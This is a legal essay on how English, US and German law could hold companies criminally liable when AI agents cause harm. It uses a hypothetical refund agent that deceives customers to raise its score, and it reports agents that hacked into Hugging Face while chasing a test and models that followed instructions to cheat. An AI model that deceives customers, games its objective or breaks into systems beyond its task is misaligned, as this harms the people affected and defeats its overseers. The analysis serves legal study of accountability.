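American law holds companies responsible for the crimes of much more junior employees, yet it runs into the same difficulty. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in an article on Mondaq, imagine a struggling hospital that uses an agent to bill the US government and tells it to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months the agent starts using false billing codes that bring in more money. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who commits it "knowingly and willfully", and the hospital's staff were at worst negligent. Convicting the hospital is also difficult, because corporate guilt in the US depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

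In their other example, a trading firm's agent has learned from an old copy of US law, which did not yet expressly ban spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders to move the price while planning to cancel them. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it widely. A human trader who relied on the same copy would probably still have spoofed "knowingly", since that word generally refers to the facts, not the law. But no human trader at this firm knew the facts.

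Peterson and Nolette add that an agent's decisions may be too opaque for anyone to prove intent, even if a court were willing to look for it. The Hugging Face attack weakens this point a little, because some agents wrote that their actions might be unauthorised. Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to rely more on civil law for now, and suggest that legislatures could make negligence enough for some crimes or drop the mental requirement.

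In the second version, the head of customer operations saw the complaints and ignored them. If one deceived customer in ten comes back to insist on a refund, as in the earlier illustration, then about 11,000 customers demanded their money and got it, in addition to the 100,000 who lost theirs. A slow bank might explain a few complaints about late refunds, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for thousands of complaints from people with written confirmation of refunds that the retailer never issued.

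English fraud law helps the prosecution here, because the manager need only have known that a statement might be untrue. A manager who suspected the truth and deliberately left the complaints unread could meet that test. A manager who was simply too busy to read them was careless, which is not fraud. The prosecution would also have to prove dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause loss. The defence would probably argue that the manager never made the false statements, since leaving software switched on is less obviously making a statement than writing one.

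The third version is easier to decide. The head of customer operations learns in March exactly what the agent is doing and leaves it running until June because the sales figures look good. Subject to the same argument about who made the statements, both the manager and the retailer commit fraud from March onwards.

Rank still matters. If the person who understood in March was a supervisor on the complaints desk who told nobody more senior, the supervisor may be guilty, but section 250 does not make the retailer guilty, because someone who supervises one desk hardly manages a substantial part of a large retailer. The company is therefore safer if the supervisor does not pass on bad news, which gives its senior managers a reason not to ask.

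### Setting a goal and leaving the rest to the machine

Critics of the model doubt that managers who don't know about misconduct are always innocent. A manager who wanted to cheat customers once had to find a clerk willing to lie to them. With an AI agent, the manager may only need to set a target and leave the method open, and experiments suggest that people find this easier than cheating directly.

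In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people each watch ten die rolls in private. Participants earned one US cent for every point in the reported results, so reporting a one as a six earned five extra cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to let a machine report for them, and the experiment varied how they gave it instructions.

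| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

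The dial is the closest match to the retailer's choice of score, but probably fewer people wanted to cheat than the 15% honesty rate suggests. Only participants who turned the dial all the way to accuracy counted as honest, and anyone who stopped a notch short counted as a partial cheat. The stakes were also tiny and nobody risked prosecution, so the experiment cannot show how a manager would behave under a particular liability rule. Even so, the gap between 95% and 15% is very large, and the honest share had already fallen to half when participants only chose examples.

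The effect seems to depend on being able to get the result without spelling out the method. Using a machine was not enough to produce it. When another 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, but there was no clear sign that they asked machines for more of it than they asked of people.

However, people were much less likely than AI models to obey the instructions. Across the die game and a task about declaring income for tax, people obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Köbis and colleagues reported in the working-paper version that the AI models obeyed about 60% to 95%. The models were GPT-4 and others of its period, so the exact rates may be out of date. Even so, a company that replaces a clerk with an agent may lose both a safeguard for customers, since the clerk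 might refuse to cheat, and a potential witness against the manager if the clerk agrees.

Defenders of the identification model can reply that people who turned the dial to profit were not ignorant, because they had good reason to expect misreporting. A manager in that position can have a guilty mind without using the word "lie". Wilful blindness, which means shutting one's eyes to the obvious, can count as knowledge. Recklessness is enough for some offences, but it requires that someone saw the risk.

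The reply works well for the manager who looked away from the complaints, but less well for the manager who only chose the score. In the die game, the only way to earn more than the rolls allowed was to lie. But a retailer can keep more money honestly by rejecting undeserved claims, so choosing that score is weak evidence that the manager wanted customers deceived.

A Singapore contract case suggests how a court might look for the person behind a program. B2C2, a trading company, used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the exchange showed few or no other orders. In April 2017 a failure on Quoine's side triggered that price, and Quoine's software bought ether at about 10 bitcoin a unit on behalf of other customers. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. A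 four-judge majority held Quoine liable, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. But neither side knew about the trades when the programs made them. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) therefore asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the offer, and wrote the program to take advantage of that. He did not need to have predicted the exact mistake. The court would also count what the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned later if they let it continue in order to profit from the mistake. It treated wilful blindness as actual knowledge, but found no unconscionable conduct by B2C2 or its programmer.

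In the refund case, similar reasoning would cover a manager who chose the score so that the agent would deceive customers, and a manager who found out about the deception in March and let the agent keep running. That reasoning would not bind an English criminal court, which would also require much stronger proof. The Singapore judges were dealing with deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what the programmer set them to do. Nobody programmed the refund agent to send false messages, so a court that traced them back to the person who chose the score might find that this person had never imagined them.

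## The vicarious model: the agent's conduct counts as the company's

In England, a complaints desk supervisor who knew about the refund agent's lies is probably too junior to make the retailer guilty of fraud. A US federal court might convict the retailer, because under the vicarious model almost any employee's crime can count as the company's.

### A rule borrowed from civil law

The model's American name, *respondeat superior*, is Latin for "let the master answer". People injured by a careless employee had long been able to sue the employer, and in 1909 the US Supreme Court applied the same idea to crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States*. Employees of the railroad had violated the federal Elkins Act by paying secret rebates to companies that shipped sugar. The railroad objected that a fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The Court, which had human agents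 in mind, upheld the conviction and saw no good reason why companies should not be held responsible for the "knowledge and purposes of their agents, acting within the authority conferred upon them".

In *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*, Thomas calls this an accidental doctrine. The Elkins Act itself attributed employees' acts to the railroad, so the Court was only applying the statute. Lower courts then used the same rule for statutes that did not mention attribution, and by 1943 the Supreme Court treated it as settled.

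To convict a company, a federal prosecutor must prove that someone working for it committed the offence with a guilty mind, acting within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The person's rank does not matter. The benefit requirement excludes few cases, because courts ask only whether the company could have gained. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California* (1998), an appeals court upheld a company's conviction even though the employee had diverted the company's own money and shared it with a friend in politics.

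A company's precautions are not a defence to a criminal charge. Courts have convicted companies whose employees broke an explicit policy or disobeyed a direct instruction, as in a 1972 case against Hilton Hotels. A good compliance programme can still persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, and it can reduce the sentence after a conviction. Most US states have a narrower rule, under which only senior managers' conduct counts, so US law differs most from English law in the federal courts.

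### Why the rule still needs a guilty person

*Respondeat superior* transfers guilt from a person to a company, so a person must first be guilty. Thomas stresses that one individual must satisfy every element of the offence. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court appeared to add together what several employees knew, but it later denied having created a rule that allows this, and several other appeals courts have rejected the idea. In most federal courts, what the retailer's complaints and finance teams separately knew would probably not combine into knowledge of a fraud.

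The rule works well for software that people design to break the law. Diamantis's *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) describes two sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace who agreed to fix prices and programmed their software to do it. One program set prices just below those of outside competitors, and the other matched the first. US prosecutors had no trouble with the case, because the sellers' executives had made the agreement themselves.

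Nobody at the retailer agreed to anything. A prosecutor could look for a careless engineer instead, but Diamantis explains why this may fail. The engineers often work for a different company, and they work in teams, so each person's contribution may be necessary for the misconduct but not enough to cause it on its own. Sometimes there is no careless engineer, because the system learned to misbehave even though everyone did their job properly.

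The AI agent can't take the place of the missing employee either. It isn't employed, so a court has no scope of employment to examine, and in Diamantis's view it has no mind and so can't intend to benefit anyone. Oddly, the retailer could be guilty if one junior supervisor knew about the lies, but not if it had also replaced that supervisor with software.

### Treating the agent like an employee

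Diamantis's fix starts from the original reasons for holding employers responsible. When companies began to employ people in large numbers, their employees injured others in ways the companies could not predict. Few employees could afford compensation, and victims often could not find out which employee was to blame. Courts responded by treating the employee's acts as the employer's. *Algorithms Acting Badly* gives two justifications for this, and neither depends on the worker being human.

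The first justification for vicarious liability is control. An employer can train, supervise and dismiss its staff, and liability gives it a reason to use those powers well. A company can similarly test an algorithm, watch what it does, update it and shut it down. The second justification is benefit. A company that keeps the profits of an activity should bear the harm the activity causes. Shareholders who lose money when the company pays a fine also gained when the business did well.

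Either justification alone would make companies liable too often. A social media company fully controls its platform, but it would be unfair to blame the company automatically whenever a user commits identity theft there. A business that uses a search engine benefits from it, but cannot stop the search engine from misusing personal data. Diamantis would therefore count an algorithm's conduct as a company's own only if the company both substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. He wrote on Oxford Law Blogs that this test protects companies from liability that would be unfair because they never sought to benefit, or unproductive because they could not have fixed the algorithm.

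Control consists of the powers to design the algorithm, switch it off, modify it and override its decisions. No single power is decisive, but a company has more control the more of them it holds. In the refund case, these powers might be divided as follows.

| | Retailer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chose the task and the score | Trained the model |
| Switching off | Can take the agent out of service | Can probably withdraw the model |
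| Modification | Can change the score and the instructions | Can retrain the model |
| Overriding | Can pay a refund itself | Probably cannot |
| Benefit | Keeps £10 million and saves on staff | Earns a fee |

The retailer meets both parts of the test. It cannot retrain the model itself, but Diamantis also counts indirect power, such as enough commercial influence to make another company act. The developer may also meet the test, since more than one company can control the same algorithm. A court would have to decide whether the developer's fee was a substantial benefit.

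Two deaths show how the result depends on who could control the machine. A self-driving car owned by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Uber designed, monitored and modified the software and could override it or shut it down, so under this test Uber itself killed her. A robot killed Wanda Holbrook in the factory where she worked, but it is unclear whether the factory's owner could have modified or stopped the robot. If it could not, the robot's maker might be the right defendant.

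Under the test, the refund agent's false messages count as the retailer's own statements, which would defeat the argument that the company never "made" them. But fraud also requires knowledge and dishonesty, and *Algorithms Acting Badly* deliberately leaves those mental elements to other rules.

Diamantis made a proposal about the guilty mind in an earlier article, "The Extended Corporate Mind", which draws on a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include outside aids to thought, such as a calculator. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, Diamantis would sometimes treat companies as if they "know" the information on their servers and "intend" the decisions of their automated systems. On this view, the retailer knew that its messages announcing a refund were false, because its payment records showed no refund.

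If this kind of knowledge were enough for guilt, a company could be guilty of fraud because of an ordinary software fault. A lost connection to the payment system, for example, could leave the same two facts on the same servers. To rule out such a fault, a court would also need the second half of the proposal, intention. It might ask whether the false messages served the agent's goal, or infer intention from the company's pattern of conduct, as Diamantis has also suggested.

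*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) argues more simply that a company should be liable for an algorithm it controls and benefits from as if the algorithm were a human employee. Prosecutors and victims could then use rules that courts already know, and a company could no longer reduce its legal risk by replacing a clerk with software. But a court would still have to decide what the imagined clerk knew, since a clerk who knew that the refunds had not gone out would be guilty of fraud, while one who honestly believed that they had would be innocent. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) later found that most available models of vicarious liability failed its criteria, which included good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and support for explainable software.

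### Civil law is already part of the way there

Many civil claims do not require a guilty mind, which makes it much easier to hold a company responsible for its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that they could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount later. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued in effect to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

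The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not decide whether an airline that had taken such care would be liable. The ruling is therefore narrower than the principle it is often cited to prove, that companies are liable for their chatbots. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

California has removed the same excuse by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The retailer could still raise other defences, for example by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The person suing must also still prove the rest of the claim.

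In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him more than 100 times, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024, the judge allowed part of the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the screening of applicants to it. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The theory treats Workday, rather than its software, as the agent, and the claims that survived in 2024 were about discriminatory effects, so they do not require proof of intent.

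In 2024, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offered a more general theory. They described AI systems as risky agents without intentions and argued that the law should judge them by objective standards. A court could ask whether the system's conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or presume that the system intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that use the system would be responsible if it fell short. Customers who believe a refund is coming will foreseeably stop asking for it, so the retailer would have a weak defense under either approach. These standards fit civil claims better than criminal fraud, where the prosecution must prove what the defendant actually knew.

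Anat Lior, another legal scholar, argued in 2020 for treating AI systems as the agents of those who use them. She also discusses a related comparison with parents and animal owners, which Weigend takes up in *Forms of Robot Liability*. Nobody can fully predict a dog's behaviour, but it is fair to hold the owner responsible for harm that training and supervision could have avoided. Weigend thinks similar reasoning supports a company's liability for a robot, at least if the robot had a recognisable tendency to cause harm. After the incidents of 2026, developers would struggle to argue that nobody could have recognised such a tendency in their agents.

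### Agents that leave their task

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do. Under the usual American definition, an act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A company might argue that an AI agent that departs from its task is also acting outside that scope. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, note that a research agent might use sources other than those the user specified, even against explicit guidance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face departed much further from their instructions.

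This argument does not help the retailer, because its agent lied about refunds while doing the refund work. OpenAI would have a better case, but a federal court that applied the employee rules to AI agents might still reject the argument, since disobeying an order does not take an employee outside the scope of the job. Employees who act on their own also tend to have private motives, such as revenge or greed, while the agents at Hugging Face were still trying to pass OpenAI's test. However, cheating on a test arguably serves no purpose of the company that set it.

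Diamantis's version replaces the scope test with a control test, which is whether the company had substantial power to prevent the injury. OpenAI probably did, because its staff could have stopped the run after an alarm but let it continue. The answer would be less clear if an agent had given no warning before it attacked someone.

### Buying a service instead of hiring staff

The retailer might also argue that the agent was a service it bought from another company, rather than anything like an employee. A shop that sends parcels by courier isn't normally liable when the courier's van hits a cyclist, because the courier is an independent contractor.

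Courts decide whether a worker is a contractor by looking at the working relationship, whatever label the contract uses. *Algorithms Acting Badly* cites a Virginia case that lists four factors: who selected the worker, who pays, who can dismiss the worker and who controls the work. On all four, the refund agent looks much more like an employee than a courier. The shop tells the courier where to take the parcel but doesn't control the driving, whereas the retailer set the agent's goal, could rewrite its instructions and could have read every message it sent.

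The argument is stronger if a supplier runs the whole refund service, chooses the score and keeps the messages to itself. The supplier would then be the more natural defendant, and companies might arrange their contracts accordingly. Diamantis expects companies to get around any fixed rule by dividing up the powers over an algorithm, so he prefers a flexible standard that counts indirect influence. He admits that the parties would then have to spend heavily on proving who controlled what, and that companies could not be sure in advance whether they would be liable. A small shop on a large developer's standard terms would probably have too little influence to count as controlling the agent.

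### Harm that no company could practicably prevent

Even a company with full legal control of its agent may be unable to stop every harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage when the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company often could not have known the employee's plan and cannot watch every employee all the time, whereas the murderer knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out. The article argues that AI agents raise the same problem. They pursue goals that their makers and users do not fully know, and watching every decision could cost more than the agent is worth.

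Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must also be able to penalise AI systems directly. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems, that would hold its own assets and lose them if it caused harm. The proposal is speculative because it assumes the systems would treat losing money as an obstacle to their goals.

The article is right about deterrence, however, because a penalty cannot make a company take a precaution that does not exist or that costs more than the activity is worth. But compensation is a separate matter, because victims have the same losses whether or not anyone could have prevented them. The article also accepts that a company should be liable if it directed or encouraged the harm, or could easily have prevented it. The retailer fits that description because it rewarded the agent for keeping money and could have used a simple program to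 compare each promised refund with the payment records.

### The careful company and the careless one

A second retailer might penalise false statements in training, test its agent for months and check a sample of its messages every day. Its agent might still learn to deceive a few hundred customers in a way the checks missed. If courts treated agents exactly like employees, this retailer would be guilty of the same offence as the first.

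Critics have complained for a century that this rule is too broad when applied to human employees. Thomas agrees, since a company can be convicted for the crime of a rogue employee whom managers tried hard to stop, but thinks the damage is manageable. White-collar offences tend to have demanding requirements for a guilty mind, which limits what a prosecutor can attribute to the company. Since the late 1990s, federal prosecutors have also followed detailed guidelines that bring them closer to asking whether the organisation itself was to blame.

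The first of these limits might not hold for AI agents. If a company "knows" whatever is on its servers and "intends" whatever its software decides, the guilty-mind requirement will exclude far fewer cases. The careful retailer would then have to rely mainly on the prosecutor's restraint, which is poor protection against a fraud conviction.

Diamantis also considers *respondeat superior* too broad for human employees. He replies in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that the control-and-benefit test decides only whether the company acted, so courts can combine it with a better test of fault. One candidate is William Laufer's test of whether an average company of similar size and structure would have had the guilty state of mind in the same circumstances. Another is Pamela Bucy's test of whether the company's ethos encouraged the crime. The second retailer would have a good chance of acquittal under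 either test.

Weigend accepts the combination of control and benefit but would add a fault requirement through a special statute. A company would be guilty only if it was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising the robot, for example by letting it keep teaching itself without monitoring. This distinguishes the two retailers correctly, and Weigend thinks that even countries that require some fault by managers could adopt it, because supervising robots is important enough to be management's job. The agent's conduct would no longer be enough to convict the company, and conviction would depend on what the company had failed to do to prevent it.

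## The failure-to-prevent model: guilty unless precautions were reasonable

The UK already has offences that make companies liable for failing to prevent wrongdoing. Under this failure-to-prevent model, even a junior employee's wrong can make the company guilty, as under *respondeat superior*, but the company has a defence if it proves its precautions were reasonable.

### From bribery to fraud

Parliament first used the model against bribery. Under the identification model, a company whose sales staff paid bribes abroad was usually not liable if its directors didn't know about them. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, in force since July 2011, makes a company guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone to win or keep business for it. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

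In 2018, the first jury to consider that defence rejected it and convicted Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees. The firm had discovered that its managing director had paid bribes to win office contracts, and had reported the matter to the police. It argued at trial that a small firm working in one open-plan office did not need elaborate rules.

The Criminal Finances Act 2017 applied the model to companies whose staff or representatives help other people evade tax, in the UK or abroad. Companies had worried that no court would call a procedure "adequate" once it had failed, so the Act changed the wording of the defence to require procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances. A company can also argue that it was reasonable to have no procedures.

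Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* uses the same wording for fraud. It took effect on 1 September 2025 (Home Office, *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA*, 2024). The prosecution must prove four things.

- The company is a large organisation. In the previous financial year it must have met at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million on its balance sheet, and more than 250 employees. For a parent company, the figures cover the whole group.
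- The wrongdoer is an associated person, which means an employee, agent or subsidiary, or anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person with authority to act for another.
- That person committed a fraud offence on the Act's list, or helped someone else to commit one. The list includes fraud by false representation, false accounting and cheating the public revenue.
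- The person intended to benefit the company, directly or indirectly, or a client whom they were serving on its behalf.

The company then has to prove that, more likely than not, it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or it was reasonable to have none. If it fails, the court can impose an unlimited fine. Prosecutors don't have to charge the individual. But WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) notes that they must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the individual committed fraud.

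The Home Office's guidance on reasonable procedures sets out six principles. Senior managers should commit openly to preventing fraud. The company should assess its fraud risks, choose procedures in proportion to them, check the people and firms that act for it, train its staff, and keep reviewing whether the procedures work. A company that never assessed its risks will rarely have a defence, though following the guidance does not guarantee one.

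The guidance suggests that a risk assessment should cover opportunity, motive and rationalisation, and that a company should consider whether its bonuses and targets encourage fraud. The Home Office had human staff in mind, but a retailer that followed this advice for its refund agent would have had to examine the score, and might have noticed that lying could raise it.

### No person, no fraud

Suppose the retailer is a large organisation. Its refund agent does the work that clerks used to do for it, and the false messages left it £10 million better off. Yet section 199 almost certainly does not apply, because it requires an associated "person" who "commits a fraud offence", and an AI system is not a person in English law.

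Reading "person" to include software would not be enough, because fraud also requires dishonesty. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), a court first establishes what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, then decides whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. With software, the first step again raises the question whether a program can know or believe anything.

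A prosecutor might turn to the developer instead. The developer is a legal person, and its software keeps adjusting the agent, so it probably performs services for the retailer and counts as an associated person. But the prosecutor would also have to show that the developer committed fraud, which requires someone there to have known about the lies, and in this case nobody did.

The prosecution therefore fails before the court considers the retailer's precautions, whether the retailer tested its agent for months or never read any of its messages. If clerks had knowingly sent the same messages to benefit the shop, the retailer would have had to defend its procedures in court.

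The gap could matter less if the retailer settled. UK prosecutors can agree to suspend a charge under section 199 while the company pays a penalty and reforms, and a company that wants to avoid a trial may simply accept that fraud took place. WilmerHale notes that accepting this is quite different from proving each element to a jury. In 2016, for example, Sarclad settled a charge of failing to prevent bribery, and in 2019 a jury acquitted the three individuals accused over the bribes. But a retailer with such a good argument that nobody committed fraud would have little reason to settle.

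Hacking and market manipulation are not on the list of fraud offences. Ministers can add only offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already listed, and certain kinds of money laundering. That probably excludes the basic English hacking offence, which does not require dishonesty. In *The regulation of Market Abuse*, Aristodemou and Ryder consider whether the UK should create a failure-to-prevent offence for market abuse. If Parliament copied the wording of section 199, the new offence would not cover a trading agent that learned manipulation by itself, because no trader would have committed the abuse.

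### How an employee can bring the offence back

Section 199 can still apply if an employee commits fraud by approving what the software wrote. WilmerHale gives the example of a listed company that uses AI to draft an announcement of its half-year results. The draft reports that an important project has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows that nobody has signed the contract but expects it to go through, and approves the announcement to raise the share price. The director also assumes the company could blame the software if anyone later questioned the statement. The contract negotiations later collapse.

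In WilmerHale's analysis, it largely doesn't matter that the error began in the AI system, because the statement became the company's own when the company released it. Investigators would focus on what the director knew when approving the statement. They would look for the instructions given to the software, since a request for "a positive investor update" might help show what the director wanted. They would also ask what training the director had received and whether there was a chance to check the draft against the contract.

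This is a fairly easy case because the director knew that the contract was unsigned. But an employee who approves 500 refund messages a day might know only that AI systems sometimes make mistakes. WilmerHale suggests that approving a statement without checking it, despite recognising a real risk that it is misleading, may indicate dishonesty. The only knowledge that English fraud law requires is that a statement might be untrue, and nearly everyone who uses AI knows this about its statements, so the dishonesty requirement has to separate fraud from carelessness. A jury would probably want more specific evidence, such as a screen that showed the promised refund next to an empty payment column. WilmerHale thinks that AI only marginally increases the risk of a dishonesty finding.

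A record that a company trained its staff on AI's weaknesses is evidence that its procedures were reasonable, but also weakens an employee's claim to have trusted the software.

The prosecution would do better to focus on the complaints supervisor who discovered the lies in March, because rank doesn't matter under section 199. If the supervisor committed fraud by letting the messages continue in order to protect the retailer's profits, the retailer would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable. The defence could still dispute whether leaving software switched on counts as making a statement. A supervisor who kept quiet to avoid trouble with a manager also may not have intended to benefit the retailer.

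Having employees approve the agent's messages is a sensible precaution, but it rather perversely increases a retailer's exposure to section 199, because those employees could commit the underlying offence. A retailer that removes every human from the process has less exposure, despite having worse precautions.

### Slabe's offence without an underlying crime

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Darryl Slabe proposes to close the gap by dropping the requirement for an underlying offence. Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, previously led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia.

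Under this proposal, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Using a system internally would count as deploying it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. The court would not have to decide what the AI system knew or intended. Slabe describes this as in substance a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove that it took care.

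Slabe calls Diamantis's extension of *respondeat superior* "an elegant repair" but gives three reasons for preferring a new offence. One is that under *respondeat superior*, the quality of a company's safeguards does not affect whether it is guilty. That is true of the basic rule, but Diamantis would let courts add a separate test of fault, so this objection does not defeat the full proposal.

The other two reasons are harder to answer. Diamantis would sometimes infer a company's guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove such a pattern, because investigating an advanced AI system is complex and expensive. An offence defined by harm would also spare prosecutors from fitting software's behaviour into crimes written for people. They would need to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system.

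Slabe wants a criminal offence because damages transfer money between two parties without any declaration that someone did wrong. They also depend on someone suing, which a victim may not want to do. After the break-in, Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage, probably the sensible commercial choice for a smaller company. A criminal court could publicly condemn the conduct, order the company responsible to withdraw a model, or put that company on probation with a supervised safety programme.

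The proposal has a drawback, however, because much harm is lawful. A retailer's agent may ruin a competitor by offering lower prices, and nobody would want to prosecute that. Requiring an underlying offence separates wrongful harm from other harm, so a statute without that requirement must define harm carefully.

A legislature could instead keep the existing definitions of crimes and drop only the requirement that the AI system had a guilty mind. The test would be whether a person who knowingly did the same thing would have committed an offence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar comparison at a US Senate hearing in September 2026. He argued that reports on the summer's hacking would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". This version would cover the break-in and the false refund messages, but not the pricing programs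 that kept prices high without communicating, since people who did the same would usually break no law.

Slabe's phrase "developed and deployed" also fits the Hugging Face case better than the refund case. OpenAI did both with its agents, but the retailer only deployed its agent, unless choosing the score counts as developing it. The company that trained the retailer's model might meet both conditions, because Slabe also treats public release as deployment. So that company might have to defend its precautions in court while the retailer, which chose the score and kept the money, did not. Changing the phrase to "developed or deployed" would fix this. The statute would also have to specify whether 100,000 losses of £100 count as one harm of £10 million.

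### The Hawley-Murphy bill

The main US proposal deals only with hacking. The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that no human at OpenAI or Anthropic told the agents to attack outside companies. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thought that after several incidents a company could no longer deny knowing what its agents might do. That is a good argument for recklessness, but a company can know that its agents sometimes hack without knowing that one is breaking into a particular server.

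Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the hacking law to make two groups criminally and civilly liable.

- An operator, roughly what UK lawyers would call the deployer, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
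- A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy suggested that executives could go to prison. The standard for holding operators liable is not entirely clear. 葉 describes a mixture of knowledge and recklessness, while Hawley spoke of "reckless deployment" by users and "reckless design" by AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

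The developer's standard comes close to a failure-to-prevent offence, and it can apply without a human hacker. After the summer of 2026, any leading developer should know that its agents can hack, so most cases would depend on the safeguards. The main difference from section 199 is that, on 葉's description, the lack of safeguards is part of the offence, so the prosecution would normally have to prove it. "Should have known" is also a standard of carelessness, which is low for a crime that could put someone in prison.

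The refund agent would fall outside the bill because it did not hack anything. The bill was also at a very early stage in October. LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators planned to introduce it, while Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they already had. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the September hearing stressed competition with China instead. The day before, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding".

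### German supervision and American banks

Germany has no criminal liability for companies, but its authorities can fine them. Section 130 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (OWiG) applies when the owner of a business intentionally or negligently fails to supervise it properly, and someone in the business breaches a duty whose breach is punishable by a criminal penalty or a fine. It applies only if proper supervision could have prevented the breach or made it much harder. Other sections extend the duty to supervise to a company's directors and allow the authorities to fine the company when the directors fail in it.

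In 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig used these rules to fine Volkswagen €1 billion over diesel engines whose software cheated emissions tests. They found that the company had failed to supervise the department that developed the engines. The penalty itself was €5 million, and the other €995 million took away the economic benefit. A retailer that had kept £10 million of its customers' money could likewise lose that gain on top of any penalty.

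German authorities do not have to identify the employee who broke the duty, but they must prove that supervision was poor. If the breach were fraud, section 130 would probably have the same difficulty as section 199, because German fraud law also requires intent. Section 130 may reach further where a business can break a regulatory duty through carelessness.

American law requires banks to maintain a programme to detect money laundering, with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Wilfully failing to maintain one is a federal crime, even if prosecutors do not prove that anyone laundered money. Slabe cites TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024. The Justice Department found that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to settle the criminal and regulatory cases.

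A similar law for AI agents could require deployers to test and monitor them. Prosecutors could then act against a retailer for running an unmonitored refund agent, even if no customer had lost money yet. But they would struggle to prove wilfulness if the retailer had never thought about the risk. Someone would also have to specify what a compliance programme must contain, as lawmakers and regulators have done for banks.

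### What reasonable procedures for agents could mean

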